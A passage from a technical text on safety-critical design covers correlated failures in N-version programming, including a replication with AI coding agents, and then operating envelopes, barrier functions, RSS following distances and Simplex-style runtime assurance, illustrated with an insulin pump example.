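*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) describes the best-known experiment on independence. Knight and Leveson had 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program, which was part of a simplified anti-missile system. The program had to evaluate 15 geometric conditions on up to 100 radar points, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle, and then decide whether to launch an interceptor.

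The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that testing would not remove the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs. For each input they compared 241 results, most of them intermediate, with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. They counted any difference as a failure.

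Individually, the programs were reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right in more than 99.9% of cases, and the worst failed 9,656 times. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* estimates that independent programs with the same individual failure rates would have failed together about 127 times. The difference is far too large to be chance, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence for these programs.

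Programs from different universities also failed together, and one pair from Virginia and Irvine did so 325 times. Some students checked whether three points lie on a straight line by testing for an angle of zero and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and only 37 in another, but the first program failed whenever the second did. About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities.

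The structure of the task may have made the overlap larger. Bishop describes how this happens when a program combines several conditions with a logical "or". Because any true condition makes the whole result true, an error in one condition can change the result only when all the others are false. If that happens for 1 in 10 inputs, two programs with independent internal errors will fail together ten times as often as the product of their observed failure rates, because the same inputs expose the errors in both. The launch interceptor problem contains many such combinations, so Bishop thinks it may be close to a worst case for this effect.

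Voting still reduced failures in the Knight–Leveson data. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, calculated that single versions failed on average in about 1 of 1,400 cases and voted triples in about 1 of 27,000, a reduction by a factor of 19. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced failures by a factor of more than 600.

### The dispute over the experiment

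Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a co-inventor of N-version programming, and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph rejected the experiment as a test of their method. They argued that the students had worked without a disciplined development process, that the problem was too small to leave room for diversity, and that the testing was inadequate. In their own project, six teams wrote flight control software in six languages and removed 82 faults before acceptance, with only one identical pair among them.

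In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted identical faults but never tested whether failures were independent. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, can make both programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that the six UCLA teams had less freedom than their own students because the 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and intermediate results. All the experiments had used students, and one of Knight and Leveson's participants, who had more than ten years of professional experience, had made mistakes whose effects coincided with those of mistakes made by a student with no professional experience.

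Whether one of the objections holds depends on what the system is for. Joseph argued that a voted system gives a wrong result only if the versions make similar errors at the same time, while Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed. If two versions in the pump compute different wrong doses, the patient only misses a dose. An aircraft in flight cannot go without a command, so Knight and Leveson's count is the right one for aircraft.

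A NASA-led project provided the best evidence on whether a stricter process would change the result. Four universities wrote 20 versions of a program for an inertial measurement unit, using a method close to UCLA's, and Kelly was on the team. According to the reply, this group also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Bishop reports that many of the faults in these versions came from misunderstandings of the specification, and that three versions combined by voting still failed, on average, a quarter as often as a single version.

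Later results partly support the critics. In an experiment by the University of Iowa and Rockwell, the teams asked far fewer questions about the specification, and coordinators sent every correction to all of them. Bishop found that no specification faults remained after acceptance testing and that voting gave an average improvement of about a factor of 13. A disciplined process can therefore reduce shared faults, but it does not show that the remaining failures are independent.

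The benefit of voting is also hard to predict as the versions improve. When Littlewood and colleagues removed the worst programs from the Knight–Leveson data one by one, the benefit at first fell from a factor of 19 to 7, then rose to more than 40 in several of the later steps. In the NASA data, the benefit fell as the versions improved. Triples were 64 times better than single versions when single versions failed in about 6 of 1,000 cases, but only twice as good when single versions failed in 4 of 100,000. Littlewood and colleagues acknowledge that neither experiment was designed to measure this, but the results are a reason not to apply an improvement factor from one project to another.

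### Programs from coding agents

Language models have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the launch interceptor experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. It combined five agent systems with 23 models and had each combination write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then run on a million random inputs.

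Of these 48 programs, 27 never failed, while the worst failed 10,469 times. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if they failed independently. Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three and simulated a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 11,844 of the groups never failed. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is useful despite the shared failures.

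The published totals are enough to reconstruct what the vote did. They fit a simple pattern in which 18 programs fail on the same 419 inputs, another two share 10 failures, one fails alone on 435 inputs, and the remaining 27 never fail. Of the 18 programs, 16 have no other failures, one fails on 550 further inputs, and one fails on 10,050 further inputs.

A triple fails on the 419 inputs if at least two of its members are among the 18 programs. There are 153 pairs of such programs, each of which can join any of the 30 others, and 816 triples made up entirely of such programs. That makes 153 × 30 + 816, or 5,406 triples. A further 46 triples contain both programs that share the 10 failures. The average is

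(5,406 × 419 + 46 × 10) / 17,296 = 130.99,

which is exactly the published figure. The remaining 11,844 triples have no failures, as reported.

In each triple, the vote removed every failure that only one member had and none that two members shared. Much of the improvement came from outvoting a single bad program, whose 10,050 unshared failures account for 209 of the average of 387. A randomly chosen program has the common mistake with a probability of 37.5%, and a randomly chosen triple fails because of it with a probability of 31%. In Eckhardt and Lee's terms, the difficulty of those 419 inputs is 0.375, so a vote among three programs helps little on them.

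The bad program also distorts the comparison with independence, because it fails so often that its failures would coincide with those of other programs many times by chance. Without it, the number of shared failures expected under independence drops from about 115 to 31, while the observed number stays at 429.

The main mistake was calculating the wrong circle. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest circle has a radius of 5, but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. Agents from several companies made this mistake in all three languages. An error that affects 419 of a million inputs has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests, so the acceptance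 test was unlikely to catch it.

The experiment covered only one specification, which the students' programs had already shown to be error-prone. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five programming languages and three ways of writing the prompt. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests independently, the expected number of shared failures is F₁F₂/T, so two programs that each fail 10 of 100 tests should share one on average. Some tests are harder than others, which would itself produce overlap, so the researchers analysed ordinary tests and edge cases separately.

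Programs from different models shared fewer failures than programs from the same model, but far more than independence predicts. A majority vote among five programs raised the share of problems solved without any failed test from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have produced, and the figure for three programs was 43%. The figure fell below 30% when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the language or the prompt. Contest problems are small and have precise specifications, so these results cannot show how often generated programs would implement the same wrong reading of a vague requirement.

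A designer who wants diverse channels from coding agents therefore gains more from using different models than from using different languages. But even different models often made the same underlying mistakes in programs whose patterns of failure looked different.

### Estimating dependence in a design

A designer can start by tracing each channel back from its output and listing everything it relies on. Anything that appears on more than one list could make those channels fail together. The table gives the main items to look for.

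| Shared item | How it can defeat several channels | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | It omits or misstates a case, as with Ariane 5's trajectory | Ask outside experts to compare it with the real conditions of use |
| Data | The records used to build or test the channels lack the same cases | Trace the sources and test with cases from elsewhere |
| Tools | A compiler, library or coding model introduces the same error | List tools and versions, and replace one where possible |
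| Suppliers | One design or production batch has a defect | Trace parts to their maker and batch |
| Power and surroundings | A power cut, heat or vibration stops several computers | Cut the supply or raise the temperature and observe all channels |
| Inputs | One wrong sensor reading misleads every channel | Feed in false readings and see which channels react |

The pump's three channels might run on separate processors but share one blood sugar sensor and one battery. If the sensor reads dangerously high in 1 of 10,000 decisions, all three channels may command the same overdose. The designer should add this probability to the failure probability calculated for the vote, without squaring it or multiplying it by another channel's failure rate. It is more than thirty times the 3 × 10⁻⁶ calculated by assuming that the channels fail independently.

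Shared parts are easier to find than shared mistakes. To look for shared mistakes, the designer can run all channels on the same large set of inputs and record which inputs each channel fails on. Each kind of input should appear as often as it does in real use. The test also requires a reliable source of correct answers. Knight and Leveson warn against treating an answer as correct because two programs agree, since this hides the failures the test is meant to find, where both programs give the same wrong answer.

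Suppose channels A and B each calculate a dangerous dose in 1,000 of a million simulated decisions, and both do so in 100 of the same decisions. If the channels failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be 1,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 1, so the dependency factor is 100. Each channel shares 10% of its failures with the other, which suggests a β of 0.1 for this pair. With three channels, the designer should also count the decisions in which at least two fail, which gives an estimate of the voted system's failure rate that does not depend on either model.

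If a million representative decisions produce no shared failures, the designer can be 95% confident only that the probability of one is below about 3 × 10⁻⁶ per decision. That is the rate calculated for three independent channels, which was still too high for SIL 1. Random inputs may also miss rare situations that every channel handles badly, so the designer should add cases that the teams found difficult or asked questions about.

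The designer then has to explain each shared failure. If the cause is an unclear requirement, the designer should clarify it for every team. If the cause is a common misunderstanding, one channel may need a different method that avoids the problem. After any change, the designer has to repeat the tests, because the remaining failures may overlap more or less than before.

If β stays at 10%, the pump's voted channels can reach SIL 1 only if each channel's failure rate drops from 1 in 1,000 decisions to about 1 in 100,000. Adding more channels of the same kind cannot replace that improvement.

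## Defining which actions are permitted in which state

An operating envelope can block an overdose even when all the pump's channels agree on the dose, but only if the designer considered the cause of the overdose, such as exercise, when writing the rule. Designers therefore spend most of their effort finding out when each action is harmful.

### From hazards to rules

The work falls into five steps.

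1. List the hazards, the ways in which the system could cause harm. For the pump, these include low blood sugar from too much insulin and high blood sugar from too little.
2. For each hazard, find the state variables that decide whether an action is harmful. One unit of insulin may be safe at a reading of 180 and dangerous at 90, and it also matters how much of the earlier doses is still working.
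3. Divide operation into modes if the same action has different consequences at different times. The pump might have one mode for ordinary use, one for exercise and one for a failed sensor.
4. State the permitted actions for each mode as conditions that a program can check.
5. Add margins for measurement error, for delay and for the time the fallback needs to work.

Nobody can prove that the list in step 1 is complete. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems, name untreated hazards as a typical source of doubt. They suggest building a counter-case, meant to refute the safety claim. For the pump, a colleague could try to describe a day when every dose satisfies the rule and the wearer still collapses.

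### Railway interlocking tables

Railway engineers write their envelope as a table with one row for each route through a station. Vanit-Anunchai (2014), in *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables*, prints part of the table for Panthong, a station in Thailand. The conditions for one route, from signal 3-3 to signal 17, are these:

| What the interlocking checks | Requirement | Hazard |
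|---|---|---|
| Other routes | None of six conflicting routes is set | Two trains receive permission for the same track |
| Points on the route | Points 101 are locked in their normal position | The train runs onto the wrong track |
| Track | Eight track sections are clear | The train hits something already there |
| Points beyond the route | Points 102 are locked in their normal position | The train overruns signal 17 and hits another train |

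The last row is an example of flank protection, which guards against a train that passes a red signal. A train on this route should stop at signal 17. If it doesn't, it could collide at points 102 with a train leaving the neighbouring track. The other train needs points 102 in the opposite position, so locking them prevents the two routes from being set at the same time.

Permission can also depend on what has already happened. Once the signal has cleared and a train occupies the section in front of it, the signalman can no longer cancel the route in the normal way, because the driver would suddenly face a red light. An emergency cancellation releases the route only after four minutes.

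Track circuits, electrical devices that detect a train on a section of track, provide the train positions used in the table. A failed track circuit shows its section as occupied even when it is empty. Designers of other operating envelopes can treat a missing measurement the same way, by assuming the most restrictive value.

Engineers can reuse much of the work from one station to the next. *Why does it fail?* (2026) describes a method in which they write the general safety condition once, without reference to any track layout, and then combine it with a description of each station.

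### Nuclear technical specifications

A track section is either clear or occupied, but pressure and temperature change continuously, so the designer also has to decide how far ahead of the dangerous value to act. US nuclear law separates the two values. Section 50.36 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Technical specifications* (eCFR), requires every reactor licence to contain, among other things:

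- *Safety limits* on important process variables, which protect the physical barriers that hold back radioactive material. If the plant exceeds one, the operator must shut the reactor down and may not restart it until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) agrees.
- *Limiting safety system settings*, the values at which automatic protection acts. The protection must correct the situation before the plant reaches the safety limit.
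- *Limiting conditions for operation*, the lowest level of equipment performance at which the plant may run. If the plant falls below it, the operator must shut down or take a remedial action that the specifications permit.

The limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC, the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch (psi), so the specifications set that as the limit. Suppose, using invented figures, that the gauge may read 15 psi too low, pressure can rise by 5 psi per second, and the protection takes 4 seconds to work. The protective setting can then be no higher than 1,325 − 15 − (5 × 4) = 1,290 psi.

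Limiting conditions make the status of the safety equipment part of the system state. According to an NRC letter to plant operators, these conditions generally require all redundant components of safety systems to be operable, so that the plant can still withstand a single failure. A reactor with one of two emergency pumps under repair is therefore outside its envelope, even if it is running normally. The same principle would let the insulin pump dose automatically only while its alarm and sensor pass their self-tests.

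The standard specifications for US pressurised-water reactors define six modes, from power operation to refuelling, by conditions such as reactor power and coolant temperature. The required equipment depends on the mode. When equipment fails and repairs take too long, the operator moves the plant to a mode that does not require that equipment.

Part 53, a newer set of rules for commercial plants, keeps the limiting conditions but defines the operating limits more broadly. *Maintaining capabilities and availability of structures, systems, and components* (eCFR) describes these limits as values beyond which the plant could fail to perform a required safety function, whether or not a physical barrier is involved.

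### Limits that a pilot can override

Flight envelope protection keeps an aircraft's speed, bank angle and structural loads within limits, but manufacturers differ on whether pilots can override those limits. In normal operation, the Airbus A320's computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees or, with the flaps retracted, exceeding 2.5 times the force of gravity, however far the pilot moves the sidestick. On the Boeing 777, the control wheel resists once the bank passes 35 degrees, but the pilot can bank further by applying more force.

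With a hard limit, a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain can pull the stick all the way back without judging how much the wings can take. An overridable limit lets the pilot risk damaging the aircraft to avoid something worse, which may save the aircraft in a situation the designers did not foresee, but it also lets a frightened pilot exceed the limit unnecessarily. The choice between them depends on whether the designers' analysis or the pilot's judgement is more likely to be right when the two conflict.

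Hard limits also rely on good measurements, and false sensor data can cause them to counteract the crew's inputs. Airbus therefore makes the limits depend on the mode, so that after certain failures the computers switch to control laws with fewer protections. The wearer of an insulin pump always has a kind of override, because they can inject insulin by hand.

### Why being within limits is not enough

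*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote et al., 2021) distinguishes two sets of states. The *constraint set* contains every state that currently breaks no limit. The *safe set* contains only states from which the system can continue to stay within the limits. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not hit anything, so its state is in the constraint set. It would need about 140 metres to stop when braking at 7 metres per second squared, so its state is not in the safe set.

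A set S can serve as a safe set if, for every state x in S, the system has at least one available action u that leads to a state in S. The system can then stay in S indefinitely, because each new state also has such an action. If a state in S had no such action, every action available there would take the system out of S, so a monitor could not permit any of them.

Control theorists call the set of all states from which a system can stay within its limits indefinitely the *viability kernel*. From any state outside it, the system will eventually break a limit whatever it does. *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints* (2021) defines the envelope as all pairs of a state and an action that keep the system in the kernel. The system stays safe if and only if it chooses only from these pairs. The kernel depends on what the equipment can do, so worn brakes shrink it even when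 the limits stay the same.

The pump has a similar problem, because it cannot take insulin back. Suppose blood sugar must stay above 80 and each unit of insulin lowers it by 40. A wearer at 100 with one unit still active is within the limit now but will fall to 60 even if the pump withholds further doses. The safe set must therefore be defined using the predicted level, which is the present level minus 40 for each active unit.

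### The barrier condition

A control barrier function is used to test whether each action keeps the system within a set of safe states. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan et al., 2019) starts with a function h(x) that is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. In the 1940s, Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set exactly when h is not decreasing at any point on the boundary. This condition restricts actions only at the boundary, where the system may have to change course immediately.

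The barrier condition applies everywhere in the set and becomes stricter near the boundary. In its simplest form it is

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. The safety margin h may shrink, but only in proportion to how much of it is left.

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall and must stay at least 2 metres away. If x is its distance from the wall and v its speed towards it, then h = x − 2 and dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ α(x − 2). With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second when it is 12 metres away and 1 metre per second when it is 4 metres away, but it may not move any closer at 2 metres. If an error has brought it to 1 metre, the limit is −0.5, so it must back away at half a metre per second or more. Ames and colleagues point out that steering the system back into the safe set helps in practice,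 because noise and modelling errors can push it out.

The example assumes that the robot can set its speed directly. A heavier robot controls only its braking, and at 5 metres per second it may be unable to slow down as fast as the formula requires. A function qualifies as a barrier function only if every state has an available action that satisfies the condition, so the heavier robot's function must include its stopping distance: h = x − 2 − v²/(2b), where b is the deceleration it can rely on. If b is 2 metres per second squared, the stopping distance from 5 metres per second is 6.25 metres, so the robot must be at least 8.25 metres from the wall.

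Systems that decide at intervals need a version in steps. *Safe Control Design through Risk-Tunable Control Barrier Functions* (2023) uses

h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) × h(present state),

with η between 0 and 1. At η = 1, a single action may use up the entire margin, and at η = 0.5 it may use up half. As *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes, a monitor can apply this form directly by checking one step ahead.

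### A safe following distance

Other drivers complicate the definition of a safe set. On a busy motorway, a neighbouring car could always swerve into a car in the middle lane, so a rule that demanded absolute safety would keep automated cars off the road. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) instead requires that an automated car never cause an accident, given reasonable assumptions about what others will do. Its model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), was developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye.

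For a car following another, RSS assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as B. The car behind needs a response time ρ before it reacts, and in the worst case it accelerates at a during that time. Then it brakes at b or harder. If the rear car drives at v₁ and the front car at v₂, the minimum safe distance is

d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b) − v₂²/(2B),

or zero if the result is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car needs. Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two have the same speed, the gap only shrinks until both have stopped, so it is smallest either at the start or at the end.

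Suppose both cars drive at 30 metres per second, or 108 km/h. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that predicts the movements of other vehicles, uses a response time of 0.8 seconds for highways. For illustration, let a be 2, b be 6 and B be 8 metres per second squared. The rear car covers 24.6 metres before it brakes, by which time it is driving at 31.6 metres per second. It needs another 83.2 metres to stop, which brings its total to 107.9 metres. The front car stops within 56.3 metres. The safe distance is 107.9 − 56.3, or about 52 metres.

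When the gap falls below this distance, the car may not accelerate at more than a during the response time, and after that it must brake at b or harder until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front. Each dangerous period begins with just enough room to stop and ends in a safe state, so the same reasoning applies to the next one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later examined the model with formal verification, including the rule for two cars driving towards each other.

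When several cars are nearby, the automated car calculates the highest acceleration the rules permit with respect to each one and uses the lowest as its limit. This works because the rules never contradict each other. If RSS also required a car to speed up when another approached fast from behind, a car with a braking vehicle ahead might have no permitted action.

The proof holds only while the assumptions do, and the distance depends heavily on them.

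| Assumption changed | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 52 m |
| Front car can brake at 10 instead of 8 | 63 m |
| Wet road halves the braking of both cars | 79 m |
| Response takes 1.5 seconds instead of 0.8 | 82 m |
| Front car can stop instantly | 108 m |

The last row relies on the fewest assumptions, but its gaps are so large that traffic could hardly flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values, because the values determine what each driver may expect of the others. Regulators have already done this for a related model. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) takes its figures from UN Regulation 157, including a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and maximum braking of 7 metres per second squared for the other vehicle.

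No single set of values suits all conditions. *VLM-CASE* (2026) cites studies of real traffic in which values that matched average human driving were sometimes too lax for bad conditions and needlessly strict for good ones. In the example above, a car that kept its 52-metre dry-road distance in the rain would be 27 metres too close.

Developers of automated vehicles limit this problem with an *operational design domain*, the conditions for which they designed the system, such as certain roads, speeds, weather and times of day. This envelope covers the whole driving function and determines whether the vehicle may drive itself at all. Its conditions have to be measurable. A car can measure wheel slip and wiper speed, but not whether the rain is "heavy". The domain also needs a margin, because a car that detects ice only after reaching it still has to slow down and stop on the ice.

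### The pump's dose limit

The pump's envelope has to keep blood sugar above a floor after all the insulin has taken effect:

permitted dose = (glucose − error − floor) / sensitivity − insulin still active.

Suppose the sensor reads 180 but may be 20 too high. The floor is 80, each unit of insulin lowers blood sugar by 40, and one unit is still active. The true level may be only 160, which is 80 above the floor. That leaves room for two units in total, and one is already in the body, so the pump may deliver one more. If the formula gives a negative number, the pump delivers nothing.

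In the stepwise form of the barrier condition, the margin h is the predicted level minus the floor. The predicted level is 160 − 40 = 120 and the floor is 80, so h is 40, and one unit of insulin would use all of it. With η at 0.5, the pump could deliver only half a unit now and, if nothing else had changed, a quarter of a unit at the next decision. The total delivered would approach one unit more slowly, leaving time to notice if blood sugar was falling faster than expected.

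The formula does not yet allow for delay. If the sensor lags ten minutes behind the blood and the level is falling by 2 per minute, the true value is another 20 lower. Subtracting this as well cuts the permitted dose to half a unit.

Exercise can make insulin work more strongly, so the pump needs a separate mode for it. If each unit then lowers blood sugar by 80, the same readings give (180 − 20 − 80)/80 − 1 = 0, and the pump must wait. If the sensor fails, the formula has no glucose value, so the pump stops automatic dosing and sounds an alarm, and the two-hour limit on stopping begins.

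Changing modes can be dangerous even if the rule for each mode is correct. Suppose the pump delivers the permitted unit in ordinary use and the wearer then starts to run. Two units are now active, each with an effect of 80, and together they could lower a true level of 160 to zero. The pump cannot undo this by switching to exercise mode. Either the wearer has to announce exercise well in advance, or the rule for ordinary mode has to allow for exercise starting at any time. The second option is safer but would permit no dose in this example.

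### How an envelope goes wrong

An envelope gives no protection against a hazard that its author left out. Vanit-Anunchai's *Verification of Railway Interlocking Tables using Coloured Petri Nets* used a computer model of an earlier, single-track layout at Panthong to search every sequence of train movements for collisions. To test the search, he deleted one table entry, which required a certain platform track to be clear. The model then let a train in towards that track while another train stood on it. The search could find this because the model contained other trains. But the model assumed that drivers always obey signals, so the search could not have shown that flank protection was missing.

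Extra protection can hide such gaps. When Vanit-Anunchai added flank protection to his later model, the number of reachable states in one scenario fell from 187,016 to 16. He found that the added protection masked errors in the basic route conditions, and he recommends checking those conditions without flank protection first.

A limit can also be so tight that the system cannot do its job. In the later model, some situations with one train at a platform and four approaching always ended with every remaining train waiting for another to move. No trains collided, but staff would have needed an emergency procedure to clear the station. In another scenario, before flank protection was added, the number of possible end states fell from 57 to 3 after Vanit-Anunchai improved the model and included the routine signalmen use to request and cancel routes. Better planning can therefore sometimes relieve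 a deadlock without loosening a safety rule.

If the pump's designer cautiously raised the allowance for sensor error to 40 and the floor to 120, the pump could not deliver any insulin at readings of 160 or below, even if no earlier insulin was still active. If the reading took more than two hours to climb past 160, the envelope itself would have caused the missing action.

Some actions are harmful only in sequence. Without the term for active insulin, the pump's formula permits two units at a reading of 180. Six minutes later the insulin has barely begun to work and the reading is still about 180, so the formula permits two more. After an hour the wearer could have received 20 units, enough to lower blood sugar by 800, although every dose passed the check. With the term included, the first dose reduces the next permitted dose to zero.

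The pump calculates active insulin from its record of past doses because no sensor measures it. The record is therefore part of the system state and needs the same protection as a sensor reading. If a restart erases the record, the pump has to calculate active insulin as if it had recently delivered as much as the envelope would have allowed.

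## Enforcing the envelope and falling back safely

Suppose the pump's algorithm requests three units of insulin when the envelope permits one. The pump can deliver nothing, deliver one unit, or switch to a simpler dosing program. All three prevent the overdose, but they differ in how much insulin the wearer gets and what the designer has to build.

### Blocking, correcting and handing over

An interlock that blocks actions is the simplest to build, because it only has to allow or reject each action. It suits separate actions, such as clearing a signal or delivering a dose, where waiting is safe. It works badly for continuous control. If an interlock rejects a steering command at 100 km/h, the car still travels 28 metres in the next second, so the designer has to specify what the wheels do in the meantime.

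A filter replaces a forbidden command with the nearest permitted one. In the usual mathematical form, it finds the command u that minimises

‖u − u_requested‖²

among all commands that satisfy the barrier condition. The robot that had to stay 2 metres from a wall could approach at no more than 1 metre per second from a distance of 4 metres. If its planner requests 3 metres per second towards the wall and 2 to the side, the filter reduces the first number to 1 and leaves the second alone. At 12 metres, where the limit is 5, it changes nothing.

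Hobbs and colleagues note that filters intervene more smoothly than a switch between two controllers but need more computation. The nearest permitted command may also be of little use. For example, if the robot's destination is directly behind the wall, the filter can keep the robot in front of the wall indefinitely.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so its early attempts can damage a real machine. A shield is a mechanism that corrects unsafe actions during this training. *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020) defines shields that stop changing a system's outputs within a fixed time after a fault. The guarantee holds only for a single temporary fault of a kind the designer has described in advance.

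Handing over temporarily replaces the whole controller with a second one, which must be able to do at least the essential part of the job. This makes sense when the first controller's next command is likely to be as bad as its last.

### The Simplex architecture

The best-known design for handing over is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues introduced in the 1990s so that engineers could try out new controllers safely on critical systems. It has three parts:

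- The *advanced controller* does the job well, but nobody has proved it safe. It may be a neural network or a human pilot.
- The *trusted controller* is simpler and usually performs worse, but engineers can verify that it keeps the system within its limits from a known set of states. It provides the fallback.
- The *decision module* monitors the system and chooses which controller's commands to carry out.

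In each control cycle, the system goes through four steps.

1. The decision module reads the system state, and the advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The module calculates the state that this command would produce by the next cycle.
3. It checks whether the trusted controller could still keep the system within its limits from that next state.
4. If so, it passes the command on. If not, it switches to the trusted controller immediately.

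This keeps the system safe as long as the trusted controller can recover from the starting state. In every later cycle, either the advanced controller's command leads to another recoverable state, or the trusted controller takes over in a state the module has already found recoverable. The argument does not depend on how the advanced controller works, so developers can retrain or replace it without repeating the proof. Hobbs and colleagues still warn that run-time assurance, the general name for such methods, is no substitute for some confidence in the advanced controller.

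Engineers can implement the check in step 3 in two ways. They can calculate the set of recoverable states in advance and store it, which makes the check fast, but for complex systems this calculation may be impossible or may find only a small part of the true set. Or the module can simulate the trusted controller from the next state and check that it reaches a condition known to be safe, such as a standstill for a car or a holding circle for an aircraft. Simulation works better when the surroundings change, but its predictions become less accurate further into the future.

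*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi et al., 2021) shows that even the fallback does not need to be verified in advance. In this design, an unverified planner proposes a sequence of commands in every cycle. The sequence starts with the advanced controller's command and ends in a state where the system can safely remain, such as parked at the roadside. If the decision module confirms that the whole sequence is safe, it stores the sequence and carries out the first command. If the check fails or takes too long, the system continues with the stored sequence from an earlier cycle.

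The proof requires a safe sequence at the start and an accurate model of the system. In one simulation, 15 F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks crossed a circle from all sides. Two collided without the decision module, but with it all of them stayed 1,500 feet apart. A module that rejected every new sequence would also be safe, so Mehmood and colleagues prove separately that the advanced controller keeps control throughout if all its commands are recoverable and the planner and the module always recognise this.

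### The latest moment to switch

Suppose an automated car drives at 20 metres per second towards a broken-down lorry 100 metres ahead. The trusted controller can only brake. It slows the car at 5 metres per second squared, and the brakes take half a second to engage.

Let v be the speed, D the distance to the lorry, τ the delay and b the braking. After the switch, the car travels vτ before it starts to slow and another v²/(2b) before it stops. If the advanced controller holds its speed until time t, the remaining distance is D − vt. The car stops in time if

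D − vt ≥ vτ + v²/(2b),

which gives

t ≤ D/v − τ − v/(2b) = 5 − 0.5 − 2 = 2.5 seconds.

At that moment the lorry is still 50 metres away. A module that only checked whether the car would hit something in the next tenth of a second would not switch until the lorry was 2 metres away. If the switch comes 0.2 seconds late, the car is 4 metres short of the distance it needs and hits the lorry at √(2 × 5 × 4) ≈ 6.3 metres per second, or about 23 km/h.

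The deadline changes quickly with the conditions.

| Change | Latest switch |
|---|---|
| None | 2.5 s |
| Brakes take 1 second to engage | 2.0 s |
| Car drives at 25 metres per second | 1.0 s |
| Wet road halves the braking | 0.5 s |
| Car drives at 30 metres per second | Already too late |

A real module checks only at intervals, and the advanced controller may accelerate between checks. Suppose the module checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 2 metres per second squared until the brakes engage. If one more cycle passes before the module switches, the car starts to slow down only after 0.6 seconds. In that time it can travel 12.4 metres and reach 21.2 metres per second, and it then needs another 44.9 metres to stop. The module must therefore switch when the lorry is 57.3 metres away instead of 50.

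Each such allowance makes the car safer but also causes it to brake in situations that the advanced controller would have handled. Designers therefore measure how early their systems switch. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* simulated small local power networks controlled by neural networks, and found that switches occurred on average only a few control cycles before a safety violation would have happened. *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (2026) describes a design for robots that leaves the advanced controller's commands unchanged until it switches to the fallback, which it does before the last moment at which recovery is certain. The design needs an accurate model only of how the robot behaves under the fallback.

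### Handing control back

After braking briefly, the car again has more room than it needs to stop. If the decision module returns control at once, the advanced controller may accelerate, and the module has to switch again a moment later. Hobbs and colleagues call this chatter. It can wear out brakes and motors, interrupt other equipment and make the ride unpleasant.

The usual remedy for rapid switching between controllers is hysteresis, which uses different thresholds for switching over and switching back. The car could switch to the trusted controller when it has no spare stopping distance left, and switch back only when it has 20 metres to spare. *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures* (2023) also requires the trusted controller to bring the risk down to the lower threshold within a time limit. If the limit is too short, the car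 may be unable to brake hard enough to meet it.

However, the 20-metre rule can leave the car stuck behind the broken-down lorry. If the car switches to the fallback at 57.3 metres and the advanced controller has not accelerated, the car stops about 7 metres from the lorry. It will not have 20 metres to spare until the lorry moves, so the fallback keeps the car safe but cannot finish the journey. The designer needs to provide another way to continue, such as a trusted routine for reversing or a person who can take over.

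A system can also keep the trusted controller in control until a person resets the system. This is useful when the cause of the handover is likely to persist. For example, if the advanced controller misreads a particular junction, it may do so again as soon as it regains control. A compromise is to return control automatically at first but require a reset after the third handover within ten minutes.

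### ASTM F3269

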